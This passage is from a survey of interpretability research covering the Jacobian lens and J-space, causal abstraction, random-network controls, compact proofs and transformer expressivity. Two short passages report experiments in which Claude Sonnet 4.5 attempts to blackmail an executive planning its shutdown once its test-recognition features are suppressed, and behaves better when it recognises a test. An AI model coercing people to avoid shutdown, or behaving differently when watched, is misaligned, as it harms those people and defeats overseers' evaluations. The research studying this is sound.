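Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The case studies are selected successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. Some failures come from error nodes. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model's answer can depend on one feature suppressing another.

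The method's largest gap is attention. It copies the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why. When an induction head repeats a name such as "Aunt Sally", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" only back to the earlier "Sally" and omits the search for the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods did better on this example.

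The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that respond to correct options, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

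*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. Other researchers have adapted the original method to different systems, including a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

### Reading words from the middle of a model

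The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, improves on an older tool, the logit lens. A transformer turns its final residual stream into scores for possible next tokens by multiplying it by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. This works well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent a concept in a different direction than the final layer does.

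Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" in its second coordinate, and later layers usually move it to the first, where $W_U$ can read it. The logit lens looks for it in the first coordinate and misses it. To correct for such changes, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change at layer $\ell$ typically affects the final layer:

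$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and some position in the text, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position. The Jacobian, the matrix in brackets, gives the effect of each coordinate of $h_\ell$ on each coordinate of $h_{\text{final}}$. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one context. In the toy example, $J_\ell$ would have a large entry linking the second coordinate to the first.

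To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and sorting the tokens by these numbers gives a ranked list. The activation tends to make the model produce these tokens, now or later, but they may not appear in its answer.

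Each token has a J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so unrestricted combinations of these vectors could represent almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the closest such sum to it. These components account for at most about 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random vectors would explain.

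Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most brain processes work separately, and a small amount of information becomes consciously accessible when a shared channel makes it available to many of them. People can report this information, deliberately hold it in mind, reason with it and use it for new purposes, while routine processing continues without it. The researchers tested for each of these properties, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

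### Report and control

In the first test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens list just before the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

This success is not surprising, because a J-lens vector is a direction that tends to make the model say a word. For a harder test, they represented each concept by averaging activations instead of using the lens, and split this representation into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately at equal strength. The table gives the results of this test and of a similar experiment on two-step questions.

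| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because a change outside the J-space can still affect the J-space in later layers. Preventing this removed nearly all of the remainder's effect, so the small J-space component accounted for most of the causal influence in both experiments.

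To test directed control, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-lens list, although the model wrote only the sentence. Target concepts appeared less often when the model was told to ignore them, but still more often than when the prompt did not mention them. This is weak evidence for control, because mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. There is better evidence from a test in which the model was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying. The J-lens list included "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", neither of which was in the prompt.

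### Reasoning and reuse

Some questions require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps changed the top answer as intended in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% each with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

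The vector for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", and the swap would then have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as we would expect if the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs.

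The lens also confirmed, in a newer model, the earlier finding about rhymes. At the start of a line, the lens listed "fight", and replacing this with "light" at every position changed the line's ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in turn, each at a later layer than the last. Patching experiments located the steps at the same depths.

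To test flexible reuse, the researchers swapped the concept "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the appropriate Chinese or Asian answer each time. But over a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may store some concepts in directions that the lens cannot find. It may also compute with small numbers outside the J-space, as the parallel paths for 36 + 59 suggest.

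### What does not depend on the J-space

The theory also predicts that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for the passage's language, the answer became "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it.

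A weakness of this comparison is that the researchers made the swap only on the question's tokens, so the model could still use unaltered information from the passage. A second experiment avoids this problem. Models keep track of line length to decide where to break a line. No count appeared in the J-space when the model was continuing text as usual, but numbers did appear there when a question required the count. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the length the model reported from 46 to 65, and the first letter it gave for the count from F to S, but left the line breaks unchanged. The model can therefore use the same information in two ways, only one of which depends on the J-space.

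The researchers suppressed the J-space more broadly by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was likely to produce next, so that the deletion would not simply block the answer.

| Largely preserved | Badly impaired |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step reasoning, which fell almost to zero |
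| Finding answers in a passage | Open-ended trivia questions |
| Judging sentiment and grammar | Summaries and translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

Under the heaviest deletion, Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the impaired tasks than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did with nothing deleted. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

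Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the lost abilities as higher-order functions and lists recalling simple facts among those that do not need the J-space. The trivia result does not fit that description well. The preserved tasks mostly involve choosing among given options or judging given text, while the impaired ones require the model to produce words that may not appear in the prompt. The J-space may therefore matter for retrieving and expressing content as well as for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues concede that they cannot predict which tasks will need it, and suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic", which would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space.

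Suppressing the J-space also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when it described an imagined person's experience, so the effect is not specific to self-description. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

### Where the J-space sits, and how much it holds

The J-lens gives mostly unreadable lists in about the first third of the network. Coherent concepts appear in the lists from the middle layers, and the lists from the last few layers mainly predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call only the middle layers the workspace.

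An experiment that does not use the lens gives some support to the early boundary. It mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and tracked the resulting activations. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply between the two.

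About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many of them represent related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at any point across the whole band of layers, and one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly the whole family of animal words became active, including animals the model had not yet reached. The limit therefore seems to apply to the number of separate topics more than to the number of words.

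The network's weights also give the J-space a special role. MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads copy them between positions. When the researchers told the model that they might have inserted a concept into its activations, it correctly named the inserted concept in 54% of trials. Deleting the 1% of middle-layer heads that were best at copying J-lens vectors reduced this to 9%, while deleting random heads did not reduce it.

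### Limits and improvements of the lens

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so the concept "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how its words are related, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess. Some lists make no sense even in the middle layers. In the early layers, the lens may miss concepts that are there, because those layers are so far from the output.

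Several researchers have tried to improve the lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse it as an average over the outputs that an activation may lead to, and conclude that it mainly captures a few concepts likely to matter soon. They use this analysis to recover more of the correct intermediate concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the lens's restriction to single tokens.

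The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, deals with noise in the average. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists. It also computes the Jacobians differently and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens, but they describe the work as preliminary. A better lens of this kind could turn some failed swaps into successes, but its output would still be a list of words.

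### How far the evidence reaches

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, assessed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Nanda was convinced by the evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and considered a simpler explanation for the two-step questions. A model might represent Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city", and find the country and the capital together without using one to get the other. If so, swapping the country and swapping the answer should work about equally well at the same depth. They did not in Anthropic's experiments, but they did on some prompts when Nanda's team repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, so the simpler explanation may be right in some cases.

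The replication matters because all of Anthropic's results come from its own models. Nanda's team reproduced several of the experiments with a lens built from only 25 short prompts. They also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the lists for ambiguous sentences. Weakening these tokens made the model worse at recognising the context, which is preliminary evidence that such tokens can mark an operation as well as an intermediate result.

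Nanda is more sceptical of experiments in which the model writes a long text. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but did not do so in any of 180 trials. After the researchers deleted J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But the deletion also makes the model less likely to write that the situation is a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. The single-answer swaps do not have this problem. Nanda also expects the lens to produce many false positives, so recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

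The comparison with the brain is more disputed. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. But they point out that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which a forward pass lacks, and that the J-space shares its neurons with all the other processing. The writer Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* that a workspace theory reduced to reportability is scientifically trivial. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also notes that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, as Gurnee and colleagues also report.

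Hoel's objection is a good reason not to treat the J-space as evidence of consciousness, but it does not account for the swap results. Researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says, which did not guarantee that they would also carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. The swap results therefore support the general claim that a small set of word-like directions serves many purposes, even if "workspace" turns out to be the wrong name. This is only a tendency, though, since the reuse test failed in more than half of its trials at normal strength.

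Nanda also distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding its algorithm, and says the J-lens mainly does the first. Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that the model uses the animal to get the number of legs, but not how it retrieves that number. An attribution graph can supply some of the missing steps, but only for one prompt and only where the features and fixed attention patterns capture the relevant parts of the computation. Researchers also don't yet know what makes a concept enter the J-space when it is needed to answer a question.

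## How can an explanation of a mechanism be tested?

A mechanistic explanation names an algorithm, a place in the network for each step, and a range of inputs. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, for example, is that the model works out the state, that particular features hold it, and that later features use it to find the capital. An explanation of this kind should pass four tests:

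1. It predicts the network's outputs on inputs that nobody used in forming it.
2. It predicts how the outputs change when researchers alter the network's internal values.
3. The method that produced it does not find an equally convincing mechanism in a network that cannot have one, such as a network with random weights.
4. It does better on these tests than rival explanations of the same behaviour.

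Many interventions establish that a component is either necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the component, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers use ablation to test for necessity and patching to test for sufficiency.

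Both tests can mislead if a network has several ways to produce the same output. For instance, six neurons make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word starting with a vowel, but deleting any one of them had almost no effect because the others compensated. A component can also be necessary and sufficient without holding the value that the explanation assigns to it.

### Adding three numbers

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. Every intermediate value in the proposed algorithm must have a counterpart in the network, and changing either one must have the same effect on the output.

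*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $s = x + y$, stores it at a location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the activation at $L$, and insert it at $L$ during a run on (1, 2, 3). If $L$ holds $s$, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

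A single swap is weak evidence, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if $L$ held $x$ and $z$. Swapping in an activation from (2, 4, 7) would distinguish these cases.

| What $L$ holds | Output with $L$ from (4, 5, 6) | Output with $L$ from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $z$ | 9 | 10 |
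| $x$ and $y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $x$ and $z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $x$, $y$ and $z$ | 15 | 13 |

If the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this all-or-nothing definition is awkward for explanations that are only partly right. Researchers therefore usually report a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network:

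$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}.$$

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes another test, causal scrubbing, which replaces activations in ways that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 8) have the same partial sum. If $L$ affects the output only through that sum, inserting the activation from (2, 1, 8) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the answer at 6.

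Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the three-number example on a real language model, GPT-2 small. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested several hypotheses on each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, the activations fitted the hypothesis that the three numbers were still separate. At layer 11, only the full sum fitted. In the layers between, the best-fitting partial sum was $x + y$, though the fit was imperfect. It probably fitted best because a transformer's activations at $y$ can depend on $x$, which comes earlier, but not on $z$, which comes later.

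The hypothesis that the model had already added all three numbers scored 100% at every layer, even in the early layers where the numbers were still separate. The swap replaced a part of the activations large enough to carry all three numbers, so the output became the other input's sum whether or not any addition had taken place. A perfect score can therefore be very weak evidence, and a good test also needs a hypothesis that could easily have failed. For the middle layers, Pîslar and colleagues assign different algorithms to different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained in order to describe the rest more accurately.

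### A test that any network can pass

A network may spread $s$ over many neurons, so before swapping, researchers train a reversible map that transforms the activations so that a few coordinates hold $s$. They swap those coordinates and reverse the map. They usually use a rotation, assuming that the network stores each variable along particular directions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if that assumption is dropped and any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every answer is reachable from every layer. Under these conditions, a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, by identifying which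 two inputs went into a swap and converting the result into an activation that leads to the required answer.

The theorem only proves that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". In the proposed algorithm, one intermediate variable records the order of the names. When the maps were flexible, Pythia language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though these models can't do the task.

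Rotations gave much more sensible results. For the largest model tested, with 410 million weights, accuracy under rotations rose as the model learned the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. So the usual test is informative only because of the assumption about how networks store information. There is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the map should be.

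### Dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that significantly predicted the emotional content of the situations. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most, can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Probes recover information from randomised networks with high accuracy. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers. Searches for circuits and causal abstractions have also produced explanations of random networks.

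These findings are less absurd than the salmon, because a random network still passes on much of the information in its input. The danger is that researchers credit training with something that was there from the start. The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}.$$

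If 2 of 100 random copies match the trained network, $p$ is 3/101, or about 0.03.

In one experiment, probes on the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only those on the middle layers outperformed probes on the random copies.

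Another experiment re-examined the well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. A probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Using only the model's input vectors, the probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing those vectors through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore improve the map, but most of it is already in the input vectors.

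The paper describes this control as a low bar. A probe that passes has found something that training produced, but the network may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. For BERT, failure shows only that the trained layers did not make the information significantly easier to read than random layers did.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Random copies don't help anyone choose between two explanations of the same trained network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in many ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

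They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and looked for explanations in two ways:

- They started with the location. They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then assigned logic gates to the neurons of each circuit in every way that was consistent with the activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.
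- They started with the algorithm. They took two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate values under swaps. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, presumably because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

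XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. These counts therefore probably exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them would have to show why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an even simpler example of this ambiguity. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If we delete $B$, the output doesn't change, so $A$ alone is a perfect circuit. So is $B$ alone, and so are both together. If we prefer smaller circuits, we reject the correct answer, that the network uses both nodes, and we still can't choose between $A$ and $B$ because they are interchangeable.

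Further interventions resolve the ambiguity. If we set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real network outputs 1. An explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0, so it fails. The reverse intervention eliminates the explanation that includes only $A$. We know which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network we also have to find them.

The paper's broader proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. They would then look for the explanation $e$ with the lowest average error,

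$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{the network's answer to } q,\ \text{the answer that } e \text{ predicts})\big],$$

where $q$ is a question, such as what the output will be after a particular swap, and $D$ measures the difference between two answers. They would report how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies with the data and the random seed, and which alternatives they tested. If several explanations do equally well, they would report all of them.

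This proposal does not remove the ambiguity, but it makes it visible, so readers can see what a result depends on. If one explanation answers every question correctly, asking more questions can only reduce the number of others that do. Some researchers doubt that an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so, but the choice matters to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses.

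### Turning an explanation into a proof

The strictest test so far is to use an explanation in a mathematical proof that the network performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

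The attention head in these networks gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output scores. With the inputs 21, 10, 20 and 5, about 77% of the attention goes to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20, so 21 gets the highest score.

A computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but it is very long, and adding one more number to the input would make it at least 64 times longer.

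A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 21 and the last is 5. If the network is right when the other two are both 10, and also when they are both 20, it must be right when one is 10 and the other is 20, because its scores then lie between its scores in the first two cases. The proof assumes the worst order of the numbers, so it only has to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs group small numbers together or replace parts of the network with simplified versions.

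| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But the proofs in the last two rows of the table are almost the same length and give very different guarantees, because the better proof takes into account which parts of the network vary with which inputs.

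More accurate explanations lead to better guarantees because, in a proof, researchers have to assume the most damaging values for whatever the explanation leaves out, rather than the neutral values they use in ablation. If the explanation covers nearly everything that matters, even the worst values do little harm. Results from the 151 networks confirmed this, as the same kind of proof established a higher accuracy for networks whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number, as the explanation assumes.

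### Where mechanism meets generalisation

A compact proof puts an upper bound on a network's errors over all possible inputs, including those outside the training data, so it serves the same purpose as a generalisation bound. A description-length bound is the same for an adding machine and a table that give the same answers, but a compact proof starts from the weights and follows the computation. For addition modulo 1,000, a proof about the table would have to check a million entries, while a proof about the adding machine could follow its few steps. The length of the shortest known proof therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the function.

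The proof also doesn't rely on a sample being representative, but it requires an exact definition of the possible inputs and the right answers, which nobody has for ordinary text.

Comparing rival explanations is the hardest of the four tests, and proofs make it possible. Researchers had disagreed about how networks combine the elements of a group when their order matters. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the competing explanations into proofs about networks trained on rearrangements of four and five objects. Its own explanation gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs than the earlier explanations did, and it concludes that those were incomplete. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging any mechanistic explanation, because the guarantee reflects the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects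 its simplicity.

### Why the proofs do not scale

The need to assume the worst also keeps these proofs from working on larger networks. In Gross and colleagues' transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is the sum of a simple matrix that the researchers understand and a small remainder in which they found no pattern. In the real network, the remainders mostly cancel out. If researchers can't explain why, their proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the remainders all add up in the same harmful direction.

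The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. If 10,000 errors each shift a score by 0.01 in a random direction, the total shift is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but that made the proof longer.

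They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays small. If so, even someone who understood every meaningful part of a large model might be unable to write a compact proof about it. One alternative would be to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case, which would be weaker than proofs but would suit a network whose errors behave like random noise.

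The experiments also leave out MLPs and the normalisation steps found in ordinary transformers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes a step towards realistic models. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but the one used here learns from the activations of every layer at once. The paper outlines how the crosscoder's features could in principle provide a compact proof, and derives a measure of how strongly the features interact. Stronger interactions make it harder for a proof to treat the features separately.

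### Is complete reverse engineering still the goal?

Such difficulties have led some researchers to change their plans. In December 2025, Nanda announced in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and would instead work on AI safety problems where it could measure progress on existing models.

Sparse autoencoders were one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, and had mostly judged them by how well they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. It learned more when it tried to use them. If the features were the model's real units, classifiers built from a few of them should handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. These classifiers usually did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The autoencoders were still useful for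 discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

These results are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against reverse engineering in general. The autoencoders lose part of the computation, and their features depend partly on how researchers train them, so the autoencoders could fail at these tasks even if the model had clear parts. But without the applied tests, improving reconstruction scores might have looked like steady progress towards understanding.

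*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's account of its new approach, describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in standard tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They did not have to know how the model recognises a test to find a direction that worked.

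The Google DeepMind team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time, and does not claim that it should stop. One argument for continuing is that the value of basic discoveries is hard to foresee. Newton, for example, could not have justified the study of mechanics by listing its later uses. The usual reply is that most progress comes from many modest improvements, and that these can already reduce the risks from AI.

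The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes another argument, based on incentives. Methods for looking inside a model require extra work and then have to compete with methods that treat it as a black box, so the methods that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. Tests of usefulness can also produce false positives, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that they need random controls and estimates of uncertainty as much as any other test. If neurons are as clear as Goodfire's researchers believe, complete reverse engineering may take less work than it seemed to in 2025.

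The strongest reason to continue is that researchers can succeed in practice without knowing the algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues set a more demanding standard of understanding, the ability to predict a network's behaviour on any input. Researchers can design a practical test only for a problem they have thought of, whereas a correct description of the algorithm would also cover inputs that nobody has tried.

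## Do networks learn general algorithms or collections of narrow rules?

A general procedure and a large collection of narrow rules can give the same answers on familiar inputs but different answers on unfamiliar ones, such as longer sequences or larger numbers, just as the adding machine and the table for addition modulo 5 can. Some general procedures, however, need more sequential steps than a network can perform in one forward pass.

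### Following a deck of cards

Suppose someone shuffles a deck of five cards many times. Each token describes one shuffle, such as "swap the first two cards", and a model has to give the final order. A 12-layer transformer can't use the obvious method of applying 100 shuffles one after another, because each layer processes all positions in parallel and only later layers can build on its results.

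A faster method combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which works even if the order of the cards before them is unknown. For example, swapping the first two cards and then the second and third has the same effect as moving the first card to third place. Seven rounds of pairing reduce 100 shuffles to one, and ten rounds reduce 1,000. If each layer does one round, every extra layer doubles the length of the sequence the network can handle. For any fixed number of layers, though, some sequences are too long.

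With three cards, a network can avoid this limit. Every shuffle is then a rotation, a flip that swaps two cards, or a rotation followed by a flip, and each flip reverses the direction of all later rotations. The network only has to compute whether the number of flips before each rotation is odd or even, then add up the rotations, subtracting the reversed ones. Attention can count over the whole sequence at once, so longer sequences don't need more layers.

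Following five cards probably has no such shortcut. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) recounts earlier proofs that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth with gates that count their inputs. Following five cards is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class solvable by circuits whose gates have only two inputs but whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, no such transformer of fixed depth can follow the cards through arbitrarily many shuffles. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, but *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) still lists this as a conjecture.

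### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate text can overcome the limit, because every token it writes becomes an input to the next forward pass. In the card example, it can write down the new order after each shuffle. Each forward pass then only has to apply one shuffle, or part of one, to an order already in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the number of written steps.

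| Written steps for an input of $n$ tokens | For $n$ = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | About 10 | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | About 1,000 | Anything a finite automaton can do, and some harder problems |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | 1,000,000 for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

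A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. A five-card deck can be in 120 orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track its order through a series of shuffles. A transformer can do the same if it writes about $n$ intermediate steps for an input of $n$ symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where writing a logarithmic number of steps helps.

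The proof that written steps add this much uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. It has no tape, so it has to search its own text for the last symbol it wrote at the current place. This is difficult because attention computes averages, so place 2 on the tape might appear as 2/4 after four steps and as 2/10 after ten. But the pairs (2/4, 1/4) and (2/10, 1/10) point in the same direction, so normalisation makes them identical and attention can then match them.

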